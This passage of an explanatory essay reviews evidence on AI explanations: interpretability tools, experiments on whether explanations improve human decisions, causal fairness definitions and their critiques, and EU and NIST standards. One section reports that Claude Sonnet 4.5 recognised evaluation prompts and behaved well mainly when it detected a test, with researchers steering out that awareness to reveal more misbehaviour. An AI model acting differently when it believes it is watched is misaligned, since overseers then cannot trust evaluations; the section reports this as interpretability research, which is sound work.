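One tool for such work, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. For the Dallas question, a good lens should bring up "Texas" before the model answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that finds these intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions did, though they describe the work as preliminary. Lindsey does not yet think that tools that translate internal activity into text are reliable enough to be a primary line of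 defence.

### A fault that the tests had missed

Defenders of explanation can reply that even an incomplete explanation can reveal a fault, and that an unreliable one can still give a useful lead if someone can check it by other means. The best documented example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% on the company's existing tests for misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

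The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on prompts suggesting a test with its activity on prompts suggesting a real user, and treated the difference as a rough representation of "this is a test". When they subtracted that difference from the model's activity and reran the tests, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

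The researchers were far from having a full account of the model, and Nanda stresses that ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing here. The 8% is an inexact estimate of how the model would behave with real users, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and altering a network's activity can have side effects. But the researchers could test the explanation by changing the model and measuring what happened. A refused applicant who receives a list of shares usually has no access to the model, so he can't check his explanation this way.

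## Do explanations help people decide?

A loan officer or a doctor can rarely test an explanation by altering the model either. The explanation may still help them make better decisions, which is a separate question from whether it is faithful. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations improve decisions, mostly with people who take advice from a model while they work. The results provide little evidence about other uses of explanations, such as debugging a model or contesting a refusal.

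### What the standard experiment compares

In the standard experiment, one group of people makes decisions alone, a second group also sees a model's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. To measure the effect of the explanation, researchers have to compare the third group with the second. A difference between the third group and the first could come from the advice alone, since people can do better just by following a model that is more accurate than they are.

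A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI system's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map explaining it. Their accuracy was 82.5%, then 87.7%, then 88.5%. Of the 6-point gain, 5.2 points came before the surgeons saw a heat map, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Because the same surgeons went through all three conditions in order, practice may account for some of the improvement.

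### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study put different people in each condition, so practice in one condition could not affect performance in another. The decisions people made were either right or wrong, and Haag expressed the differences between conditions in standard deviations of people's accuracy.

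| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained advice against advice alone, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

A difference of 0.09 is very small. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of the people who see only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people judged the prices of used cars, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, 0.09 is about one more correct decision in every 100, and 0.52 is about six.

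One more correct decision in 100 could still matter to a hospital that makes thousands of decisions. But the true figure may be lower, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects on average. Haag rated each study for flaws such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The 0.05 is not statistically significant, but its interval includes 0.09, so the lowest-risk studies don't rule out an effect.

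Haag also compared types of explanation and found average effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These differences could easily be due to chance. The experiments may also be a poor test of counterfactual explanations, whose main purpose is to help refused applicants, not people who take advice from a model.

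Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so the averages are poor evidence about Rudin's interpretable models. The averages also hide some variation. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, for instance when it directs attention to the information the decision requires. That is plausible, but few of the experiments measured how well the explanation suited the task.

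### Following advice more often

An explanation can improve accuracy by helping people recognise which advice is wrong, or by making them follow all advice more often if the model is usually right. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and people accept four more of its recommendations in every 100, chosen blindly. On average, they gain three correct decisions and lose one, so their accuracy rises by two percentage points although they are no better at spotting errors. If the model were right only 25% of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy by two points.

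This seems to be roughly what happened in the used-car experiment. Mishra and colleagues recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not dealers. Each person saw 16 advertisements, with photographs and specifications, and decided whether each price was reasonable. A language model had already judged every car, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that it was right about exactly three-quarters of them.

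Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Some people in each half also saw short written explanations. The table gives percentages of all decisions, so the highest possible scores are 75% in the first column of figures and 25% in the second.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | All correct decisions |
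|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 53.9% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts | 54.1% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 58.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those who saw all three. Mishra and colleagues count this as a rise in appropriate reliance because they measure it by whether the final decision was correct. But people did not get better at overriding wrong advice. Those who saw only the overall verdict gained about three points from following correct advice more often and lost about one from overriding wrong advice less often. Blind acceptance would produce the same pattern. The result looks somewhat better for those who saw all three, but the difference between the two groups could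 be chance.

Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which was correct 75% of the time. Accepting all of it would hardly count as good oversight, though, because nobody would catch the model's errors.

The separate verdicts had a similar effect. When the verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, people who could see this followed the advice more often. They overrode 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among people who saw only the overall verdict. Yet the researchers had arranged for the model to be right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, even though the same language model had produced both verdicts. They got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that the advice was no more reliable when the verdicts agreed.

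People may even respond to an explanation that contains no information about the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered according to LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. The random highlights may have made the advice look more authoritative or made people read more carefully. Without such a control group, researchers could wrongly attribute the improvement to the explanation's content.

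An experiment that includes only correct advice can't reveal the harm from following a model too readily. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in it was correct, so anything that made participants more willing to agree would have improved their results.

### Clinicians and a biased model

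Much of the case for explanation depends on people rejecting advice when they see that it rests on an irrelevant cue. A trial in 2022 and early 2023 tested this with American clinicians, who diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure using written case descriptions and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

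The University of Michigan, whose researchers led the trial, summarized the results in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith). According to this summary, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map.

The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Predictions from biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age, but did not help the clinicians regain accuracy.

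The result weakens the argument that a professional who sees a spurious cue will reject it. It doesn't refute the argument, because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not why. A clinician who sees a highlighted rib may not realise that the model is estimating the patient's age. A statement that the model had raised the risk because the patient was over 80 might have worked better. In experiments on biased loan models, people also noticed a bias more easily when the explanation named the attribute than when the bias worked through a proxy.

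The models in the trial are now out of date, but that matters less than usual because the trial tested how clinicians respond to bad advice. A better model would give bad advice less often, but clinicians would not necessarily recognise it more quickly, and they might become less vigilant if errors were rare.

Doctors may not be able to tell whether an explanation has influenced them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI advice strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which inputs mattered did not increase its influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

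### Trust is a different measurement

Questionnaires about trust are weak evidence that explanations work if people's opinions of an explanation do not show how it affected their decisions. Researchers have still collected a lot of this evidence. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

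The correlation between explanations and trust is small but real, so explanations make some difference to trust, but explaining a system is not enough to make people trust it. The correlation does not show whether the extra trust was deserved, because it would look the same if explanations made people trust good and bad systems equally. Atf and Lewis advise designers to work on trustworthiness, which they can control, instead of trust.

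Measuring appropriate reliance takes a different kind of experiment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to do so, and in most of them people made a decision, saw the advice and could then change their minds. This lets researchers calculate two separate rates for the cases where the person and the model at first disagree:

- Of the cases where the person was wrong and the model right, in what share did the person switch?
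- Of the cases where the person was right and the model wrong, in what share did the person hold firm?

A person who always follows the model scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. An explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it improves one rate without worsening the other by a similar amount. Neither a questionnaire nor overall accuracy can show this. Raees and Papangelis found that the two most common kinds of explanation, feature attributions and similar cases, generally had no effect on appropriate reliance. Methods that made people think before accepting advice, such as asking them for their own answer first, had better results.

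Sometimes the best way to help people decide is to lower their trust in the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify tissue images from patients with an invented disease, with help from an AI that systematically made one kind of mistake. People who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its mistakes than people who were told the equivalent, that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped.

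These warnings did not explain any output, and their effect fits the view that people need to know how reliable a system is more than how it works. But the warnings protected people only partly, since those who had both the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than those who worked alone. The task was easy without help, so the AI had little to offer.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

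Explanations may have had little chance to help in most of these experiments. Participants in online experiments usually see a few dozen cases in one session and never find out the right answers. A loan officer who uses the same system for a year, by contrast, sees some borrowers repay and others default, and can gradually learn which explanations accompany bad advice.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and that explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined 74 studies gathered for that meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave any participants feedback on the right answers.

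They compared the results with and without it. Again, the differences are in standard deviations.

| Studies with explanations | Joint performance against the better of human or AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The −0.31 from Berger and colleagues compares the human and AI together with the better of the two alone, so it doesn't measure harm done by explanations. Haag compared explained advice with unexplained advice. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.8% to 63.9%, a small gain by Haag's measure. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so people with explained advice still fell 11 points short by the measure Berger and colleagues used.

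The positive estimate with feedback is encouraging but uncertain, because its interval includes zero and it rests on only 24 of the 370 results in the data. The comparison is also correlational, since none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen different tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other features of the studies, one at a time, and the pattern remained, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

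Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) have since published such experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, though they did not test explanations of a model's computation. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers made some assistants always argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

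This supports the complaint about earlier experiments, since five conversations with feedback were enough to produce a large difference. It is also a problem for defenders of explanation, because the assistants' reasons were generally no more persuasive when the answer was true. In one of the experiments, some people got only an answer from the assistant, without a conversation. The assistant's record affected how far they followed it about as much as it did for people who heard the arguments. So feedback may teach people which assistants to rely on even without explanations, whereas the analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback matters mainly when there are explanations.

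### An experiment that could settle it

Another complaint is that the participants are usually amateurs. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, who may not know enough to see what is wrong with an explanation. This is a fair criticism of the averages, but the neurosurgeons, the intensive-care doctors and the clinicians with the biased model were all professionals, and explanations helped them little either. However, none of those experiments gave professionals both months of experience with the system and regular feedback.

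An explanation may also have nothing to add to a task. Guo and colleagues propose checking for this before running the full experiment. They first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information in each case, compared with knowing only how common each answer is. Then they test how much of that gain people already achieve without explanations. The difference is the room for improvement. They applied this method to an earlier experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive, and found that the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements didn't already reflect. The experiment's disappointing results were therefore predictable, and they are weak evidence about tasks where people miss more.

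A convincing test would have professionals use a real system for several months, randomly assigned to four groups that cover every combination of having or not having explanations and feedback. It would include enough wrong advice to measure how often they override it, and a fifth group could see misleading or random explanations. If the defenders of explanations are right, explanations should help more in the groups with feedback, the benefit should grow over time, and most of it should come from catching the model's errors. If explanations only make people accept more advice, or if feedback alone works just as well, then the short experiments have missed little of the benefit.

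Such an experiment needs more people to detect a smaller effect. By a standard calculation, detecting a difference as small as Haag's 0.09 would take about 1,900 people in each group, which helps to explain why single studies disagree. But Berger and colleagues estimated that, in the studies with explanations, results were 0.60 better with feedback than without. If feedback made explanations that much more useful, fewer than 100 people in each of the four groups would probably be enough to detect it.

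Even a clear success would apply only where people soon find out whether they were right. Radiologists and lenders often get little or no such feedback, and existing experiments have found that explanations help least under those conditions.

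## Can the causal knowledge be had, and does it settle fairness?

Researchers can measure how an explanation affects people's decisions by choosing at random who sees one. They cannot randomly assign illnesses, jobs or childhoods to borrowers, so supporters of causal reasoning usually rely on a causal graph for questions about these things. Critics doubt that anyone can know the graph well enough, and some doubt that even a correct graph would show what is fair.

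### Different graphs that fit the same data

Suppose a lender records ill health, time out of work and missed payments for many borrowers, and all the effects are linear. Time out of work has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. Among people with the same time out of work, ill health is no help in predicting missed payments. Three simple graphs fit these facts equally well:

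- Ill health → time out of work → missed payments. People fall ill, lose work and then can't pay.
- Missed payments → time out of work → ill health. Bad credit records cost people jobs, and unemployment makes them ill.
- Ill health ← time out of work → missed payments. Unemployment causes both problems.

The right policy depends on which graph is true. In the first, a treatment that reduced ill health by one standard deviation would reduce missed payments by a quarter of a standard deviation. In the other two, it would have no effect on payments. As in the landline example, more records of the same kind would not show which graph is true.

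Data can still rule out some graphs. If ill health and missed payments each caused people to lose work but had no other connection, they would be uncorrelated, but in the records they are correlated. Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer the graph from data, use evidence like this. The graphs that remain are called Markov equivalent. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) simulated 50-variable chains, each with 50 equivalent graphs. One algorithm found which variables were linked but could only guess the directions of the arrows. Another did better because it relied on a stronger assumption about the random variation in the data, which was true in the simulation.

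Even narrowing the choice takes assumptions, such as faithfulness, which means that variables look unrelated only when the graph implies it. Suppose overtime helps people repay by raising their income, but hurts repayment equally by making them ill. Overtime and repayment would then be uncorrelated, and an algorithm could wrongly infer that overtime has no effect. Kugler and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption and that researchers tend to choose between such assumptions by convention.

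Many algorithms also assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of countries that eat more chocolate and win more Nobel prizes per head, probably because they are richer. If the data omit wealth, an algorithm that makes this assumption may draw an arrow between chocolate and prizes. In the lender's data, family wealth could similarly affect health, work and payments.

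A wrong causal graph can do harm. For example, if designers leave out an arrow from sex to occupation, they will treat occupation as safe to use, and their model may disadvantage women while appearing to pass a causal test of fairness.

### What the advocates concede

Binkyte and colleagues argue that trustworthy AI needs causal reasoning, but they also cite several negative results. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and co-authors examined disentangled representations, in which a model learns a separate number for each underlying factor in its data, such as an object's shape or colour. They proved that a model can't reliably find these factors from observations alone, because other ways of mixing the factors would produce the same data, so designers have to build in some further assumption.

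Invariant risk minimisation looks for a predictor that works equally well in every training setting, such as each of several hospitals, in the hope that it relies on causes and not local coincidences. In 2021, Elan Rosenfeld and co-authors showed that the method can fail to find the best such predictor if there are too few settings. Binkyte and colleagues add that more settings won't help if the same hidden common cause is present in all of them, since a misleading correlation will then look stable.

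They reply that designers often need only part of the causal graph. A lender that wants to block one unfair path from sex to its decisions may not need to know how every other variable works. Experts can supply some of the causal links, although their judgements are subjective and hard to extend to large systems. Data from varied settings can also help when the graph is incomplete, as it did in the simulated hospital.

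Another reply is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst accepts that a hidden common cause may exist and calculates how strong it would have to be to explain the result. This doesn't show whether such a cause exists, but it lets critics debate whether one that strong is plausible.

### Tests on real data

A recent test on company records shows how hard causal discovery can be. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tracked 71 types of corporate action and 11 financial statement items for 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. Three annotators, who did not see the data, judged which actions directly affect which items. They marked 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct, and the researchers left out uncertain pairs.

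The researchers then measured how often each method ranked a direct pair above one that was not direct, so guessing would score 0.5. Among pairs involving the same action, discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, while a simple correlation between each action and later changes scored 0.824. But knowing only which items the annotators often marked as affected would be enough to score 0.860, so this comparison is less informative than it looks. Among pairs involving the same item, where that knowledge doesn't help, the best discovery method scored 0.579 and the correlation 0.643. The researchers had chosen the methods' settings using the correct answers, which should have raised their scores.

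Much of the trouble was that many actions were rare. An action had to occur about 750 times for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and 40 of the 71 actions occurred less often than that. For items such as income, adjusting for the other causes the annotators had identified also made it harder to distinguish direct pairs, lowering the score of the researchers' own test from 0.647 to 0.533.

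The annotators' graph may also be wrong, since all three agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. A sensitivity analysis gives some reason to take the unexplained associations seriously, because a hidden common cause would have to be 11 times as strong as company size to account for them. This is reassuring only if company size itself has a substantial effect.

*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) describes a test by Nastl and Hardt on 16 real datasets, in which models that used only the causes found by causal discovery algorithms predicted no better in new settings than models that used every input. This is evidence against the idea that causal inputs will make models more robust, at least when an algorithm has to find the causes. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found that the performance of three discovery algorithms varied markedly across datasets common in fairness research,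 so an auditor's conclusions could depend on the choice of algorithm.

Language models can also supply causal graphs, because they were trained on much of what experts have written about causes, but they are hard to test. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4 could complete well-known test graphs almost perfectly after seeing a small part of them, which suggests that they had memorised the answers. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) checked how many variable names models could recall from each of six test datasets. They recalled many from a famous dataset on cell proteins and far fewer from the other five, though this doesn't rule out that they had seen those too.

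A model's memorised knowledge, such as that paddies are colder at higher altitudes, is still useful to a designer who wants a first draft of a graph. But success on a published graph is weak evidence that the model can find causes nobody has written about, such as the reason people in one town default more often.

### Counterfactual fairness

Suppose now that designers do have the right graph. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose using it to define fairness towards an individual. A prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols,

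P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. Here A is the protected attribute, X is everything else recorded about the person, U stands for unrecorded background factors, and Ŷ is the prediction. The arrow in A←a′ marks an intervention that changes the person's group. The calculation follows the same three steps as the loan example with savings, but changes the person's group instead of the salary.

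In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To add some numbers, suppose that a person's liking for red cars equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to the group. A member with a liking of 5 then has an aggression of 3, and would have a liking of 3 if they were outside the group. An insurer that ignores race and charges by liking for red cars unfairly charges this driver more than an equally aggressive driver outside the group. Using race to subtract 2 for members of the group makes the price fair, because the driver then counts as a 3 whether or not they belong to the group.

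The definition is attractive because it resembles the familiar legal question of whether the outcome would have been different but for the person's race or sex. It also lets designers correct for distortions in past outcomes, such as those caused by uneven policing. A simple way to meet the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect.

But the definition depends on facts that even an experiment can't reveal. Suppose that half the students in each of two groups score high on a test and half score low. In one possible world, every student would have got the same score had they belonged to the other group. In another, every high scorer would have scored low and every low scorer high. The two worlds would produce identical records even if someone could assign students to groups at random. A college that admits the high scorers takes half of each group in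 both worlds, but it meets the definition in the first and violates it for every student in the second.

The second world is far-fetched, but many less extreme ones would also fit the records. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes the same point with a more general example. Silva co-wrote the original definition and accepts that such assumptions are untestable. One response is to calculate the range of answers consistent with the data instead of choosing a single causal model.

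Kusner and colleagues' basic definition also blocks every route from the protected attribute to the prediction, which may be too strict. Path-specific versions allow some routes and block others. For example, a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s found that the university had accepted 44% of men and 35% of women. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A path-specific rule might permit the route from sex through choice of department to admission and block the direct one. The graph makes this choice visible, but people still have to decide whether the first route is fair. Someone might object that the university provided too few places in the subjects women preferred.

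### When a fair policy is worse for everyone

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) examined the effects of basing institutional decisions on definitions like these. They considered people who all want a college to produce graduates but differ in how much they value diversity, from not at all to a lot. They proved that, for all but a vanishingly rare set of possible populations, whenever a policy meets any of several causal definitions of fairness, there is another feasible policy that all these people would prefer. The result covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, and a definition that requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted.

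For example, suppose a college has 150 places and 300 applicants, 200 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one. High scorers have an 80% chance of graduating and low scorers 40%. The larger group has 120 high scorers and the smaller one 40, partly because its members went to worse schools. The effect of group on score varies between applicants, so among both high and low scorers, some would have scored high had they been in the other group and some would have scored low.

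The college sees only each applicant's group and score. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of their possible counterparts in the other group. The applicants with the highest chance have both high and low scorers among their counterparts, and the average can match that highest chance only if all those counterparts have it too. The same argument then applies from those counterparts back to the first group, so everybody must have the same chance and the college has to hold a lottery.

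| Policy | Admitted from the smaller group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for all 150 places | 50 | 92 |
| 40 high and 20 low scorers from the smaller group, 90 high scorers from the larger | 60 | 112 |

The second policy produces more graduates and admits more students from the disadvantaged group, so anyone who cares only about these two outcomes prefers it, however they weigh them.

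The college could avoid the lottery if belonging to the smaller group lowered every applicant's score by the same number of points. It could then meet the definition by using a lower cut-off for that group, much as the insurer could subtract 2. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes a different causal measure, which compares each policy with a hypothetical baseline. This measure is compatible with many of the policies that could not be improved for everyone at once.

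Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions also limits what the theorem shows. A college can apply Kusner and colleagues' definition to its prediction of a student's grades, then add other aims when deciding whom to admit, such as a minimum intake from some backgrounds. The theorem might not apply to a college that added such aims, though it would still apply to one that simply admitted the students with the highest predicted grades.

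The theorem also assumes that people judge a policy only by its results. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission could reasonably prefer the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for equal error rates, so the problem is not unique to causal definitions. They still want colleges to use causal reasoning to predict what each policy would do, but not as a rule that policies must satisfy.

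### Whether race and sex are causes

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu raise a more basic objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). A causal graph treats each arrow as a separate mechanism, which somebody could in principle change without changing the others. The Berkeley graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, so it assumes that sex exists on its own and then influences what people study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake. In their view, expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. These expectations help make up sex as a social category, so they are not effects of it.

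If so, the question of what would have happened to a woman if only her sex had been different has no clear answer, because so much else would have to change with it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) concludes in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that causal tests alone can't detect discrimination. Calling an act discriminatory is partly judging it wrong, and that judgement needs a theory of what categories such as sex mean and what people owe one another.

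The simplest version of this objection doesn't apply to counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) distinguishes changing race alone from changing race along with whatever depends on it. Kusner and colleagues do the second, which is why the driver's liking for red cars changed too. But their method still needs a graph in which race and the things that depend on it are separate variables, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that separation.

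One reply is to study something that an experimenter can change. In one experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with names common among white Americans got 50% more invitations to interview than those with names common among black Americans. The names likely changed what employers believed about an applicant's race, without changing anyone's race. On this view, discrimination is an effect of perceived race, and an experiment can measure it without settling what race is.

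Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, dispute this too. A name may also change what an employer assumes about a candidate's neighbourhood or schooling, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these assumptions are part of perceiving somebody as black. The experiment still shows that employers treat the names differently. The remaining dispute is over whether researchers should try to remove these assumptions or count them as part of the effect of race.

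*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends causal models by putting race and the features that make it up on different levels. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is red, and also because it is crimson. Nobody could turn the object blue while keeping it crimson, but its redness is still a cause. Race could likewise cause worse treatment even though nobody can change it without changing some of the features that make it up. Researchers then have to state which features make up race, and others can challenge their list.

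Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that both sides wrongly assume a causal effect must hold everything else equal. For example, a researcher studying how race affects a prosecutor reading an arrest file could compare a black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The researcher could instead compare the black suspect in Brownsville with a white suspect on the wealthy Upper East Side, because neighbourhood and race are correlated in New York. Both comparisons are well defined, and one randomised experiment can provide the data for both.

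The choice of what to hold equal can change the conclusion. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on election campaigns, Hispanic voters showed no preference for Hispanic candidates with all else equal, but they did show one when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, as they do in real life. The reanalysis is a good answer to the claim that causal methods cannot handle race as a social category. But accepting it also means accepting much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, since researchers have to decide what race includes before they can measure its effect. A prosecutor who considered only neighbourhoods would show no effect of race with all else equal and a large effect when neighbourhood varied with race, and the data can't settle which comparison people should use to judge discrimination.

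### Where causal methods have worked

The strongest causal results come from cases in which someone could make a change and measure its effect. Randomised résumés revealed discrimination by employers, and the same technique is easier to use on a model, because an auditor can run one application through it thousands of times with different names. The hiring tests on language models worked in much the same way, and the Swedish breast-screening trial and the experiments on networks' internal features also relied on intervention. None of these studies required a full causal graph of the world outside the experiment.

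There is much less evidence for methods that need such a graph. Kusner and colleagues tested their fairness measures on data simulated from a model fitted to real law students. The advice to borrowers that aims at real improvement has also been tested on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Nilforoshan and colleagues used hypothetical applicants too, so their result shows that causal fairness rules can do harm but doesn't measure the harm at any actual college.

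## How far each aim has been adopted in law, standards and practice

Governments and standards bodies have written explanation, fairness, accountability and transparency into many official documents, but have enforced them much less often. They have mostly left out causal reasoning. Because lenders, courts and colleges make decisions about people every day, governments and standards bodies have had to set requirements before researchers agree on what causes default or what race is.

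### The official lists

In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, listed in CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*. The US standards agency NIST has a framework with seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, described in its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The two lists largely overlap.

| European expert group | NIST |
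|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate item |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item |
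| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

The European group treated explainability as part of transparency, while NIST separates the two. NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. A company could meet NIST's definition of interpretability with a model that Rudin would call a black box.

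NIST partly agrees with those who put tested reliability first. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows them as the base for the other characteristics. It also warns that a transparent system may be inaccurate or unfair, but adds that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is any better. When aims conflict, NIST says, analysis can reveal the trade-off but can't determine how to resolve it.

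Neither list names causal reasoning, so an organisation could satisfy every item without drawing a causal graph or testing an intervention. The lists mostly describe properties that a system should have, and causal reasoning is a way to achieve or check some of them, so its absence doesn't show that either body considered and rejected it. For instance, NIST wants accuracy to hold beyond the training conditions, and designers might use a causal graph to predict whether it will. Binkyte and colleagues also treat causal knowledge mainly as a means of reconciling other aims. But an auditor working from either list has no reason to ask for causal evidence, so a hospital that wants it from a supplier has to require it in the contract.

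Both lists are voluntary. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the American one by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to NIST's website, the revision is still in progress, so it is uncertain whether the list will keep its item on fairness.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

Europe's main legal duty to explain comes from its data protection law, the GDPR. People subject to certain automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but for years it was unclear how much information that meant. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gave a fairly detailed answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

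A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain its assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that the details were a trade secret.

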